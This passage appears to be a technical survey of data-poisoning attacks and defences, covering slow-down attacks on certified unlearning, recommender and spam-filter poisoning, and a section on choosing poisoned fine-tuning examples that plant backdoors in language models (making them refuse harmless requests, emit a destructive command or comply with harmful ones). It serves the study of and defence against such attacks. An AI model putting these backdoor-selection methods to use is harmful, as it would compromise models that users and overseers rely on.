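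With a loss of δ²/2, the gradient for one record has length |δ| ‖∇Q‖, where ∇Q is the gradient of the network's estimate Q with respect to the network's weights. The influence norm is |δ| ‖H⁻¹∇Q‖, where H is the Hessian. Qiu and colleagues drop the Hessian because inverting it would take too much computation, then drop ‖∇Q‖ because it "varies smoothly". That leaves |δ|, which they call the most effective first-order proxy for influence. They derive that, under a limit on the sum of squared changes to the data, the change to each record should be proportional to its |δ|.

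The smoothness assumption is too weak for this conclusion, because a quantity can vary smoothly and still be 100 times as large for some records as for others. The argument needs ‖H⁻¹∇Q‖ to be nearly constant, or at least not to change the ranking by |δ|. A constant ‖∇Q‖ isn't enough. In logistic regression, the corresponding factor is exactly 1 after scaling, yet the gradient norm achieved only about 40% of the exact bound's effect per deletion in the first slow-down test.

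Another problem with the argument is that the formula measures the effect of giving a record more weight in training, whereas the attack changes the record's contents. If a recorded reward rises by ε, the temporal-difference error δ rises by ε and the gradient changes by ε∇Q, whatever δ was before. By this calculation, a record with zero error could be as sensitive to a change in its reward as one with a large error.

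The experiments show that |δ| is useful but don't test the assumption. In one setting on a simulated walking task, the agent's total reward fell from 3,718 to 2,129 when the attack altered randomly chosen records, to 929 when it altered those with large errors, and to 681 with proportional changes. Choosing records by |δ| did more damage than choosing them at random in 25 of 28 combinations of learning algorithm and attack budget. Proportional changes did more damage than equal changes to the high-error records in 27 of the 28, although Qiu and colleagues write that this was true in every configuration. None of the experiments rank records by |δ| ‖∇Q‖ or by an estimate of influence, and the paper doesn't report how much ‖∇Q‖ varies, so it is unknown how much damage the attack forgoes by using |δ|.

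### From a change in loss to the length of a step

The slow-down attacker needs the length of the parameter change, whereas an attribution score needs only the part that affects one output, so errors that don't matter for attribution can still change the length. The two also depend differently on curvature. For standard classifiers, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the average squared gradient if the labels are drawn from the model's own predictions, so a typical squared gradient in a direction with curvature h is about h. Each direction then contributes about h/h = 1 to g · H⁻¹g, the score for an example's effect on its own loss, but about h/h² = 1/h to the squared influence norm. In the squared norm, a direction with curvature 0.01 therefore counts about 100 times as much as one with curvature 1. The flat directions that Wang and colleagues found important for attribution should matter even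 more for the influence norm.

Attribution results apply more directly to another part of the exact objective, ‖Xv‖. Each entry of Xv is the estimated change in one clean example's score, the kind of prediction Koh and colleagues compared with retraining. The high correlations they found are therefore encouraging for ‖Xv‖ in linear models. But neither their groups nor the random halves used to compute the LDS came from a search for the highest possible score. An attacker who optimises a substitute will tend to find poison whose effect it overestimates, so a good correlation over ordinary groups may overstate how well the substitute works in an attack.

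The evidence on parameter changes themselves is less direct. Tan and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the training data and trained image classifiers on it. To try to undo the damage, they then shifted the weights by the summed influence of the mislabelled examples. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, this lowered accuracy from 39.7% to 38.2%, while retraining without those examples gave 45.7%. On the larger ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 61.3% to 64.3%, compared with 72.9% for retraining. These tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the weight shifts had the wrong size, the wrong direction or both.

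A deep network trained end to end also has no corresponding exact objective to approximate, because the gradient residual bound covers only linear models with convex objectives. A certificate for a deep network would need other assumptions and a different formula. When the defender certifies only a linear layer on top of a network's fixed features, the Hessian is small enough for an attacker to use without approximation. With 2,048 features and a separate classifier for each class, each Hessian has about 4 million entries.

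Kronecker factors would become useful if a defender had a certified bound for a single classifier trained jointly on many classes. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, its Hessian would have about 4 trillion entries. The Gauss-Newton step would be exact because the model is linear, and the block-diagonal step would be exact because it has one layer. Any error would therefore come from the two Kronecker steps. These steps caused 71% to 93% of the total error in Hong and colleagues' networks, but how much they would weaken an attack on this classifier is untested.

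## Exact and approximate objectives in other poisoning attacks

Most poisoning attacks share the slow-down attack's two-level problem, because each choice of poison leads to a different trained model. Four studies of other attacks, on a spam filter, recommender systems, image classifiers and language models, compared an exact or more complete method with ones that need less computation. Their targets differ too much for their figures to be compared, but each study shows how a particular shortcut affected the damage. Sometimes the shortcut did more damage than the exact objective, because the exact objective was so hard to optimise.

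### Poison that acts only through the trained model

Holding the model fixed barely weakened the slow-down attack. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) studies an attack in which a similar shortcut can leave the attacker with nothing to optimise.

A recommender system learns from past clicks which items each user is likely to want. The attacker adds fake users and chooses their clicks so that the trained system recommends a target item to real users. The exact objective is a loss that falls as the trained model ranks the target higher for real users. As in the slow-down attack, its slope has a direct term and an indirect term, which captures how the fake clicks affect the loss by changing the trained parameters. Tang and colleagues found that four earlier attacks all left out the indirect term.

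Many recommender models learn a short vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the two vectors. Fake clicks affect these vectors during training but don't appear in the prediction, so the direct term is zero. Some of the earlier attacks avoided this problem by using models whose predictions are an explicit function of the click data. This gives the attacker a direct term to follow, but that term is still only part of the slope. In the slow-down attack, the poison's loss gradient is part of the objective, so the direct term is generally not zero and the fixed-model shortcut can work.

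Tang and colleagues computed the full slope by unrolling training, which takes extra memory and time in proportion to the number of steps. They first tested it on synthetic data with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items, using 100 training steps. With the full slope, the target item reached the top ten for 56.8% of real users. When they differentiated through only the last five steps, which takes about a twentieth of the extra memory, it did so for 36.8%, which is 65% of the full-slope result. They warn that the 65% figure could be quite different for other data and models.

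Their other approximation changes the model on which the attacker crafts the fake clicks. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and fed it each item's clicks from both real and fake users. The predictions then depend directly on the fake clicks, so the direct term is not zero, and computing it takes almost no extra time or memory. On the synthetic data, the direct term alone gave a weaker attack than it did with many steps of the indirect term added. Differentiating through all 100 steps did not give the strongest attack either. Tang and colleagues suggest that small errors in the slope may help the search escape poor local optima. Similarly, in the longer slow-down test, retraining the model for every candidate weakened the influence-norm attack.

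The evidence from real data is mixed. Tang and colleagues used check-ins by 13,100 people at 14,000 venues and added 131 fake users. They crafted the fake check-ins on one model and tested them on several others. In most cases, an attack that differentiated through the last 10% of training steps did much better than an older attack that used only the direct term. But the two attacks also trained their models with different algorithms, so the missing term may not explain the whole difference. The autoencoder comparison is cleaner because only the slope changed, and in most cases there, including the indirect term didn't improve the attack. So the indirect term is necessary when the direct term is zero, but these experiments don't show that it adds much when both are available.

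### Choosing the trained model in advance

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) compared three attacks meant to make a classifier less accurate. The main test used the Enron emails, with 4,137 training examples and 5,116 word-count features. The defender removed anomalous examples and then trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier similar to logistic regression but with a different loss. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, or about 124 examples, and had to get it past five filters. Without poison, the classifier misclassified 2.9% of test emails.

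The attacker's exact objective is the trained model's test error. This error jumps when an email's predicted class changes, so it has no useful gradient, and all three attacks first replace it with a smoother function.

The *influence attack* stays closest to the original problem. It maximises the test loss by gradient steps, using the implicit formula for the indirect term. Each round retrains the model, solves a linear system with the Hessian, and projects the poison back into the region that the filters allow. This is harder for the support vector machine because its loss consists of straight segments, so its curvature is zero almost everywhere. The Hessian therefore provides little useful information, and Koh and colleagues had to smooth the loss to stop the search from getting stuck.

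The *KKT attack*, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, first chooses the model that the attacker wants the defender to end up with. A simple heuristic proposes such "decoy" models, which have high test error but still fit the clean data fairly well. With a convex loss, training produces the decoy weights w_d exactly when the total gradient there is zero:

clean-data gradient at w_d + poison gradient at w_d = 0

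The clean-data gradient is a fixed vector, so the attacker only has to find permitted poison data whose gradient comes as close as possible to cancelling it. This doesn't require retraining the model or computing a Hessian. For a support vector machine and a fixed ratio of the two classes, the problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the global optimum.

The *min-max attack* replaces the test loss with the loss on all the training data, including the poison. The attacker then tries to maximise the same function that the defender minimises, so the attack can build up the poison while training a single model. It repeatedly finds the permitted example with the highest loss and then updates the weights.

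| Attack | What replaces the test error | Time to reach 17% error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Loss on the test set | 286 minutes | 18.3% |
| Min-max | Loss on the training data, including poison | 28 minutes | 23.7% |
| KKT | Distance from a zero gradient at a decoy model | 27 seconds | 22.5% |

The KKT attack reached 17% error about 640 times as fast as the influence attack, even though only the influence attack used a graphics processor. It also did more damage in the end. On a larger set of film reviews, with 89,527 features, the influence attack was too slow to run, while the KKT and min-max attacks raised the error from 11.9% to 27.8% and 29.2%, respectively.

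Part of the difference in final error arises because all the attacks in the table treated the anomaly filters as fixed. When the influence attack updated the filters as it ran, the error it caused on the Enron data rose to 21% according to the text, or 23% according to a figure caption. That would narrow or close the gap in error, but would not change the difference in speed.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because each objective was paired with its own solver, whereas all the attacks in the slow-down experiments used the same search. Koh and colleagues' influence attack had the more accurate objective but could only search it locally. Their result therefore depends on both the objective and the search. An attacker may do better with the global optimum of a rough objective than with a poor local optimum of an accurate one.

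The min-max objective was a bad substitute at first. The loss on the training data can be high because the model fits the poison badly, even while its predictions on clean emails remain good. Such poison is also easy to filter out. An earlier version of the attack had this weakness and reached only 10.0% error against a filter that removes badly fitted examples. Koh and colleagues then kept the objective but required the poison to have low loss under a decoy model, which excludes most of the cases where the objective is misleading.

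The KKT attack and the slow-down attack's fixed-model shortcut both compute the poison's gradient at weights that don't change. The slow-down attacker uses the clean model's weights, so the approximation gets worse as the poison has more effect on training. The KKT attacker instead uses the weights of the intended final model, which makes the approximation best when the attack succeeds. However, Koh and colleagues found that an attack that targeted a very inaccurate model without reaching it sometimes did more damage than one that reached a less inaccurate target.

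A faithful objective can also depend too much on the attacker's assumptions. When the defender used a tenth of the regularisation the attacker had expected, the influence attack produced less than 10% error against a filter based on distance from the class averages, while the min-max attack still produced 22%.

The methods that need less computation are less general. The KKT attack needs a convex problem and a good supply of decoys, and it has to try different ratios of the classes, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. The min-max attack handles many classes but assumes that the test data resemble the training data, so it would be a poor choice for an attacker who wants to cause errors on a few particular examples.

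### Gradients estimated from loss values

Some attackers approximate the exact objective because they can't see inside the model. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies this case in a different attack on machine unlearning. The attacker asks for the deletion of slightly altered images that were never in the training data, and the defender doesn't check whether they were. The defender's uncertified unlearning method changes the weights to raise the loss on the images it is told to forget. The attacker wants this update to ruin the model's predictions on everything else, so the exact objective is the loss on the retained data after unlearning.

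An attacker with full access can differentiate through the unlearning update to get the true gradient. A black-box attacker can only query loss values, so Huang and colleagues had it shift the images slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compare the two losses to get the slope along that direction.

One direction gives little information about the whole gradient. Ten images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, have 30,720 pixel values in total. A random direction in a space that large typically captures about 1/175 of the gradient's length. For 100 images the fraction is about 1/550, so the estimate should get worse as the attacker submits more images.

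The headline results suggest that the attacker loses little. They give the lowest test accuracy that Huang and colleagues reached:

| Dataset | True gradients | Black-box access |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The black-box figure for CIFAR-10 conflicts with the detailed results in the same paper, where the largest fall in test accuracy under black-box attack is 38 points. That fall would leave the model's accuracy at nearly 50%, not 8.5%. If the detailed results are right, not having the true gradient reduced the attack's damage by about 45 points rather than five.

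The headline figures also come from the most successful of five sets of images, after a search over attack settings. On average, black-box access did much worse with many images, as the dimension argument predicts. With 100 images from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, true gradients lowered test accuracy by 88 points and estimated ones by 24. With ten images, true gradients lowered it by 35 points and estimated ones by 62. The results varied so much between the five sets that this last difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance, or another case of a noisy search avoiding a poor local optimum.

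The black-box attacker saves no computation. On CIFAR-10, an attack with true gradients took about 72 seconds on a graphics processor, and a simple version of the black-box attack took about 550 seconds. On ImageNet, the black-box attack took 17% to 37% longer. An attacker with full access would normally have no reason to use the estimates, so the loss of accuracy here comes from limited access. The slow-down attacker is in a better position because the objective is a known formula, and even the grey-box attacker in those experiments could compute the objective's gradient exactly on substitute data.

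### Adding up the effects of single examples

The exact objective is hard to optimize when every evaluation requires training a large model. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoor attacks on language models, in which poisoned examples teach a model to misbehave only on inputs with a feature the attacker has chosen. The attacker can use only a few examples from a pool of candidates. The exact objective is the attack's success rate after fine-tuning on the chosen set. Measuring it for one set takes a complete run of fine-tuning and testing, and there are about 10²¹ ways to choose nine examples out of 900.

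Muhamed and colleagues tested three attacks that taught a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmless requests, output a destructive command or agree to harmful requests. With the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples held fixed, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which set of poisoned examples they used.

The usual shortcut is to give each example an influence score, add up the scores and pick the set with the highest total. Muhamed and colleagues divide the resulting error into two parts. *Precision loss* occurs because the score is only an estimate of the example's effect. *Additivity loss* occurs because the combined effect of several examples isn't the sum of their individual effects, so it would remain even if every score were exact.

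They write the success of a set S as

R(S) = c + Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

where zᵢ is 1 if example i is in the set and 0 if not. The number aᵢ is the example's own effect, and bᵢⱼ is what the pair i and j adds or takes away. A negative bᵢⱼ means that the examples are partly redundant, and a positive one means that they reinforce each other. An additive score keeps the aᵢ and drops everything after them.

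Muhamed and colleagues prove that this can make the choice arbitrarily bad. Suppose four examples are worth 1 each and don't interact, while four others are worth 0.9 each but every pair adds another 0.5. An attacker who ranks examples individually picks the first four, for a total of 4. The other four would have given 6.6, with 3.6 from their individual effects and 3 from their six pairs.

One of their experiments measures additivity loss almost by itself. In the refusal setting, they tested each example alone with an exact run and combined the four best, which gave a success rate of 49%. They then built a set one example at a time, using exact runs to find the best addition at each step, and reached 76%. Because the individual scores had no estimation error, the 27-point gap must come mainly from interactions between examples. A set made of four copies of the single best example had a success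 rate of 0%.

A sudden jump in success is not enough to show that non-additivity hurts the attacker. The set built step by step succeeded 0% of the time with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four, so its success did not rise linearly. But if success were any increasing function of the summed scores, however steep, the set with the highest total would still be the best one. Non-additivity hurts the attacker only when interactions between examples change how the sets rank, as they did in the comparison of 49% with 76%.

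The slow-down attacker has nearly the opposite problem, because the influence norm of a whole set includes interactions that mostly disappear when the defender deletes the examples one at a time. An additive score might have been more faithful in that case. Whether an objective should add up the effects of individual examples depends on how the victim will process the data.

Penalising examples that resemble ones already in the set partly remedies additivity loss. The penalty reduces redundancy without any exact runs during scoring, but it can't reward examples that reinforce each other. In larger fine-tuning tests by Muhamed and colleagues, a tuned penalty brought an influence method to 76% in the refusal setting, close to the 80% of their own method. In the command setting it reached only 49%, compared with 69% for their method.

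### Optimising a proxy too hard

A proxy that ranks ordinary candidates fairly well can fail on the candidates that an optimiser finds. Muhamed and colleagues tested this with a small language model and sets of two examples, increasing the pool from 900 to 50,000 candidates. They scored sets with TRAK, a method that approximates influence with compressed gradients, then ran exact tests on the ten highest-scoring sets and kept the best. With the larger pool, the TRAK scores rose but the attack's success fell from 36% to 16%.

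Random error in the scores doesn't easily explain a fall. If the errors were independent of the true effects and both followed normal distributions, a larger pool would still improve the chosen sets on average, though by less than predicted. A fall of this size implies that the method's errors are worse among the examples it scores highest. This could happen if those examples resemble each other and are therefore redundant, or if the influence approximation becomes inaccurate for extreme gradients. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

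Optimising the proxy hard didn't always make the attack worse. In another test, Muhamed and colleagues edited the text of one example to raise its proxy score, and the score sometimes doubled. The attack's success rate rose from 38% to 69% in the refusal setting but stayed at 9% to 13% in the command and compliance settings. An attacker therefore can't tell from the score whether the attack has improved.

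The influence norm may have the same weakness. Over-optimisation could explain why the slow-down attack did worse with retraining, although ten rounds of search is mild optimisation.

### Scoring cheaply and checking a few exactly

An attacker can combine an objective that takes little compute with the exact one. Muhamed and colleagues use a quickly computed score to draw up a shortlist of sets, measure the true success of every set on it, and keep the best. The score then only has to get one good set onto the list, rather than identify the best set.

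They prove a bound on what this can lose. Let R(S) be a set's true success and R̂(S) its predicted success. If the attacker tests the sets with the highest predictions, then

R(best) − R(chosen) ≤ [R(best) − R̂(best)]₊ + min [R̂(S) − R(S)]₊

"Best" means the best of the candidates that received a score, the minimum is over the tested sets, and [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The first term is how much the score underestimates the best candidate. The second term is the smallest overestimate among the tested sets.

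Suppose the best candidate set has a true success rate of 80% but misses the shortlist because its predicted rate is 70%. Every set on the shortlist must then have a prediction of at least 70%. If at least one of those predictions is no more than 3 points too high, that set's true success rate is at least 67%, so an attacker who tests the whole shortlist loses at most 13 points. This holds even if the other predictions are far too high. An attacker who picks the top-scoring set without testing it lacks this guarantee, because that set is likely to be one that the score overestimates.

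The bound compares numbers on the same scale, but the shortlist depends only on the order of the scores. Any increasing rescaling of the scores leaves the shortlist unchanged, so the bound also holds for the rescaling that makes its right-hand side smallest. A proxy in different units, such as an influence norm, can therefore work well. The bound covers only sets that the attacker scored, so it does not guarantee a good result if the pool is poor.

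Muhamed and colleagues combined this procedure with a better score. They ran exact tests on a few hundred random sets and trained a small language model to predict the result from the text of a whole set, which lets it learn about interactions. In each round, the model scored 500,000 candidate sets, and they tested ten and added the results to its training data. Random sets alone would have provided almost no training data on the top candidates it needed to evaluate, because the chance that even one of 500 random sets falls among the top ten in 500,000 is about 1%. Training on the sets tested in these rounds raised success by 3 to 8 points over training on the same number of random ones.

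The table compares this method with TRAK combined with a measure of how similar each example is to the target inputs. An exact run means fine-tuning and testing on one set.

| Method | Exact runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| Influence scores | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Best of random sets | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
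| Learned score | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

Muhamed and colleagues report an average gain of 30 points over the strongest influence baselines. (The table shows a larger gap because it uses one influence method in all three settings.) But the 30-point figure compares 1,500 exact runs with 10. With equal numbers of runs, the gain is 21 points. Even that may be slightly high, because they report the best version of their search for each setting. Using the same simple version in all three gives 67%, 88% and 62%, still 17 points better on average than influence scores.

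With 1,500 exact runs, influence scores did no better on average than picking sets at random. They helped in the refusal setting and hurt in the other two. They are mainly useful when very few runs are possible. On the small language model, they reached 36% with ten runs, too few to train a learned score. With about 370 runs, the learned score reached 68%. Reinforcement learning that used the exact objective throughout did best, at 74%, but took about 6,500 runs, nearly 18 times as many as the learned score.

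An exact run on the larger model took about three minutes on one H200 graphics processor, so 1,500 runs took about 75 hours. Full-scale fine-tuning took 40 minutes per set, so the same number would have taken 1,000 hours. Muhamed and colleagues therefore trained the score on the short runs and used about ten full-scale runs for the final check. Success rates in the three settings were 80%, 69% and 58%, compared with 48%, 43% and 56% for the stronger of two influence-based searches. The benefit nearly disappeared in the compliance setting, so a score learned at small scale doesn't always carry over to full scale.

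Exact checks were still necessary with the learned score. When Muhamed and colleagues optimized the score more aggressively, by repeatedly swapping single examples to raise the predicted value, the success rate rose in two settings but fell from 62% to 54% in the third.

Marchant and colleagues evaluated their slow-down attacks by simulating a series of deletions, which is the equivalent of an exact run for this kind of attack and takes far less computation than fine-tuning a language model. They reported averages and did not use the retraining counts to choose between sets of poison. An attacker who crafted several sets and kept the one that caused the most retrainings in simulation would do at least somewhat better than average, so the published figures probably understate the worst case.

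## Other deletion algorithms, defences and field evidence

The influence norm and the gradient norm help an attacker only if the defender's running time depends on a quantity they approximate. Marchant and colleagues attacked one algorithm, but expected the attack to transfer most easily to others that shift a trained model towards the minimum of a strongly convex objective. Nobody appears to have tested this, so apart from one experiment on random forests, the claims below about other algorithms are inferred from their published formulas.

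### Graph models with a deletion budget

Two schemes for graph data use almost the same retraining rule as Guo and colleagues' scheme. In *Certified Graph Unlearning*, the server keeps a running total of a data-dependent bound and retrains once the total passes a "privacy budget", which has the same formula as Guo and colleagues' retraining threshold. With the default settings (noise of 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001), the budget is about 0.023.

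The bound itself also looks familiar:

γ ‖Z′‖ ‖v‖ ‖Z′v‖

Z′ contains the remaining nodes' features, averaged over their neighbours after the deletion, and v is again H⁻¹Δ. The difference is in Δ. Deleting a node changes the averaged features of the nodes around it, so their gradients change too:

Δ = the deleted node's own contribution + Σ (gᵢ − gᵢ′)

Here gᵢ and gᵢ′ are the loss gradients of remaining node i before and after its features change. The sum is zero for ordinary data.

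An attacker who reused the objectives from the image experiments, with only the planted data's own gradient, would miss this sum. Computing Δ in full would include it, but the influence norm would still omit the ratio ‖Z′v‖/‖v‖, as it does for images. It could also omit differences in ‖Z′‖ between candidates. These arise if a user asks for the deletion of a node's features but the node's links stay in the graph, because Z′ then depends on links that the attacker chose.

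The gradient norm might work better on graphs than on images. A single image's gradient norm cannot rise much above 1, however badly the model misclassifies the image, but a node's Δ has no such cap because it includes a term for every training node whose features the deletion changes. The fixed-model shortcut looks riskier on graphs, since one planted node with thousands of links could alter much of the training data.

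The scheme of Yi and Wei, called ScaleGUN, saves time by computing the averaged features only approximately. Its bound therefore has a second part:

2c₁ ‖1ᵀR‖ + γ ‖Ẑ′‖ ‖v‖ ‖Ẑ′v‖

R holds the feature values that the algorithm has not yet passed on to neighbouring nodes, 1ᵀR adds them up over all nodes, and c₁ is a limit on the slope of the loss. The hat marks approximate features. Only the right-hand part accumulates across deletions, because the approximation error on the left depends on the current features and not on past requests. The influence norm ignores the left-hand part, but this probably weakens the attack only slightly, since the server can make that part small by choosing a higher precision.

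The worst-case bounds suggest which links would matter. Yi and Wei's bound for deleting a node u contains

4√d(u) + Σ 4/√d(w)

where d is the number of links and the sum runs over u's neighbours. With 100 neighbours that have 400 links each, this comes to 60. With 100 neighbours that have only four links each, it is 240. A fake account connected to many little-connected users would therefore look worse than one connected to popular users. Retraining depends on the data-dependent bound, however, which may not follow the same pattern.

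Even a successful attack on ScaleGUN might not do much harm, because it forces the server to repeat the training, which takes up little of the time needed to retrain from scratch. On a network of 111 million papers and 1.6 billion citation links, ScaleGUN removed a batch of links in 55 seconds, compared with 6,764 seconds for retraining from scratch. All but 61 of those 6,764 seconds were spent averaging features, which ScaleGUN updates separately in about 9 seconds. If the server reused the updated features, a forced retraining would add only about 61 seconds, so each batch would take about 116 seconds, still 58 times as fast as retraining from scratch.

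The server could instead refuse to retrain. *Certified Graph Unlearning* allows this if the server both adds enough noise in advance to cover the worst-case bound for the expected number of requests and bars the deletion of highly connected nodes. The first condition is severe because, at the default settings, the worst-case bound for a node with one neighbour is about 62 million divided by the number of training nodes. The bound would fit the budget only with about 2.7 billion training nodes. The second condition would prevent the most connected users from having their data deleted, which is hard to reconcile with a right to erasure.

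Other graph models avoid the problem by design. *Unlearning Graph Classifiers with Limited Data Resources* (Pan, Chien and Milenkovic, 2023) classifies whole graphs, such as separate social groups, and summarises each one with a fixed formula that involves no training. Deleting a node then changes only its own graph's summary, so the sum in Δ has only one term.

### Random forests have no gradient to follow

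A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether a person's age is above 40. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2021) describes a version called DaRE that deletes examples exactly. DaRE stores counts at every split, and when an example is deleted, it checks whether a different split would now be better. If so, it retrains the part of the tree below that split. Otherwise it only updates the counts.

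The running time of deletion from tree ensembles also depends on the data, but it changes in jumps because the best split either changes or stays the same. An attacker therefore has no gradient to follow and no Hessian to drop. To simulate a worst case, Brophy and Lowd drew 1,000 training examples at random before every deletion, worked out how much retraining each would cause, and deleted the one that would cause the most. They measured retraining by the number of examples in the rebuilt parts, summed over all the trees.

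The table shows how many deletions DaRE completed in the time one full retraining took, as a geometric mean over 14 datasets. The lower rows are for forests whose top splits are random. The percentages are the loss of predictive performance that Brophy and Lowd tolerated when choosing how many layers to make random.

| Forest | Random deletions | Costliest of 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random splits | 257 | 52 | 4.9 |
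| Random top splits, 0.1% | 366 | 79 | 4.6 |
| Random top splits, 0.25% | 494 | 102 | 4.8 |
| Random top splits, 0.5% | 681 | 139 | 4.9 |
| Random top splits, 1% | 1,272 | 263 | 4.8 |

Deliberate selection made deletion about five times slower, but deletion was still much faster than retraining. The effect varied widely between datasets. For forests without random splits, the largest speedup over retraining fell from 12,232 to 626, while the smallest fell only from 6 to 5.

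Random top splits rarely need rebuilding because they hardly depend on the data. They made every kind of deletion faster, but the ratio in the last column barely changed, probably because the extra retraining happened mostly deep in the trees, where each split rests on few examples and losing one matters more. A defender who accepts the 1% loss can delete under attack about as fast as the ordinary forest does when it is not attacked. The stored counts take memory, though. Including the training data, DaRE without random splits used 6 to 26 times as much memory as a standard forest.

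This adversary used the exact objective with a very simple search, and it chose among genuine examples instead of crafting new ones. Crafted data might do more damage to a forest than whichever of 1,000 genuine examples takes the most computation to delete. However, a real attacker would have to own the examples that the search picks.

### When the cost rises smoothly

A defender can also do without a retraining threshold and simply keep optimising until the model is close enough to the retrained one. Doikov and Koloskova analyse this approach, in which the amount of work depends on how far apart the models before and after deletion are. For an ordinary squared penalty they prove that

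distance ≤ (share of data deleted × prediction error) / penalty strength

The prediction error is the length of the average gradient on the deleted data, including the penalty, evaluated at the retrained model. If the retrained model predicts the deleted examples well without having been trained on them, the original and retrained models are close and deletion is easy.

Their limit on the number of Newton steps depends on the same quantities, but with the error measured at the original model. An attacker could raise the deleted share by planting more data and deleting it in one request, or raise the error by planting data that the model fits badly. The defender sets the penalty. Because of the square root in the limit, deleting 500 planted images together instead of 20 would raise its main term only fivefold if the error stayed the same. For gradient descent, which uses no Hessian, the dependence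 is only logarithmic, so a tenfold increase in the error adds the same number of steps whatever the error was before.

The gradient norm is a crude substitute in the original attack, but here it is close to the exact objective. For gradient descent, it is the quantity that appears in the upper limit on the number of steps. For the Newton version, the attacker would also need the weighting described earlier, which doesn't change during crafting. The attacker gains less than in the original attack because nothing suddenly triggers a full retraining. Poison that raises the upper limit also may not raise the number of steps the defender actually takes. The theorem covers a single deletion from an exactly trained model, so it doesn't show how the work would build up over many requests.

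### Updates that always take the same time

The surest defence is a deletion algorithm whose running time does not depend on the data. Linear regression, naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour models have exact deletion formulas with this property, and Marchant and colleagues call them immune to the attack. However, this defence is restricted to simple models.

For other models, the defender can fix the number of update steps in advance, as in Marchant and colleagues' example of deletion methods for deep networks. An attack can't slow these methods down either, but they don't guarantee that the deletion worked. Poison might make the deletion incomplete or leave the model in an unpredictable state.

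Recent certified methods use a fixed amount of computation per deletion and still provide a guarantee. In *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026), each deletion takes a fixed number of gradient steps plus noise proportional to the example's sensitivity, a running total that the defender updates at every training step. An attacker could no longer use planted data to increase computation, but might be able to increase the noise, which makes the model less accurate. The gradient norm, summed over training, would be a natural score for such an attack.

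*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) also sets a fixed budget of fine-tuning steps per request. Its guarantee depends on how the requests are related. In tests that tried to detect deleted data, independent requests had the promised protection, but dependent requests certified separately might sometimes lack it. Coordinated requests from an attacker's accounts would be dependent, but the attacker has little need to keep fake data private, so the weakness matters more for honest people whose requests are linked, such as members of one family.

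With large language models, attacks already make the model less useful rather than waste computing time. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes an attacker who sends a burst of deletion requests, each of which changes the model a little, until it forgets far more than anyone asked.

### More regularisation or more noise

A defender who keeps the retraining threshold can make the model less sensitive to single examples. Marchant and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses in telling 3s from 8s. The table gives test accuracy without poison.

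| Penalty λ | σ = 1 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.0001 | 96.8% | 93.2% |
| 0.001 | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| 0.01 | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Increasing the noise σ from 1 to 10 protected better against the attack, and reduced accuracy less, when the penalty λ was larger. At λ = 0.001, the increase lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and raised the number of fast deletions under attack from about 0.2 to 8. At λ = 0.0001, it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, and the first poisoned request still usually triggered retraining.

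Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.01 at the higher noise level protected the defender far better, allowing 512 fast deletions under attack. But it also lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 92.6%, or about 60% more misread digits. Every user gets the less accurate model whether or not anyone attacks. For a model that takes two seconds to train, retraining more often is surely the better choice.

### Tighter bounds

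A tighter bound lets the defender process more deletions without adding noise or changing the model. For example, correcting the constants in the original proof would allow as many deletions as raising σ from 10 to 52, with no loss of accuracy. But the tighter bound helps with poisoned deletions as well as honest ones, so poisoned data would still reach the limit many times faster than ordinary data.

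*Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) reduces the noise instead. Many certified methods set their noise by differential privacy standards, which must hold for every possible dataset. Unlearning only has to match a model retrained on the particular data that remain, and the paper uses this narrower requirement to recalibrate two existing algorithms, one based on a Newton step. These algorithms add noise after the update, so the result does not transfer directly to a scheme that adds noise to the training objective. If a similar argument worked there, the same noise could mask a larger error and the threshold could rise.

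A bound that is tighter for poisoned data than for ordinary data would help most, but nobody appears to have designed one with an attacker in mind.

### Screening with the attacker's own score

The attacker tries to make the influence norm large, so the defender can look for examples where it is large. Scoring all of the roughly 12,000 training images of 3s and 8s would take about 8 billion operations, a fraction of a second on the graphics processor used in the attack experiments. Because the defender holds all the data, it could instead compute the full gradient residual bound for each example with little extra work, rather than rely on the influence norm as a substitute.

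Marchant and colleagues note that some genuine examples also have a large influence. Suppose the defender rejects the 1% of images with the highest scores, or about 120. If the attacker has planted 20, at least 100 of the rejected images are genuine. They are likely to be the oddly shaped digits that Guo and colleagues found hardest to remove. In a system trained on voices or medical records, the equivalent would be examples from people with rare accents or unusual conditions, and the model would get worse for those people. General anomaly detectors may not separate poisoned from genuine examples any better, because the poison consists of genuine examples with small changes.

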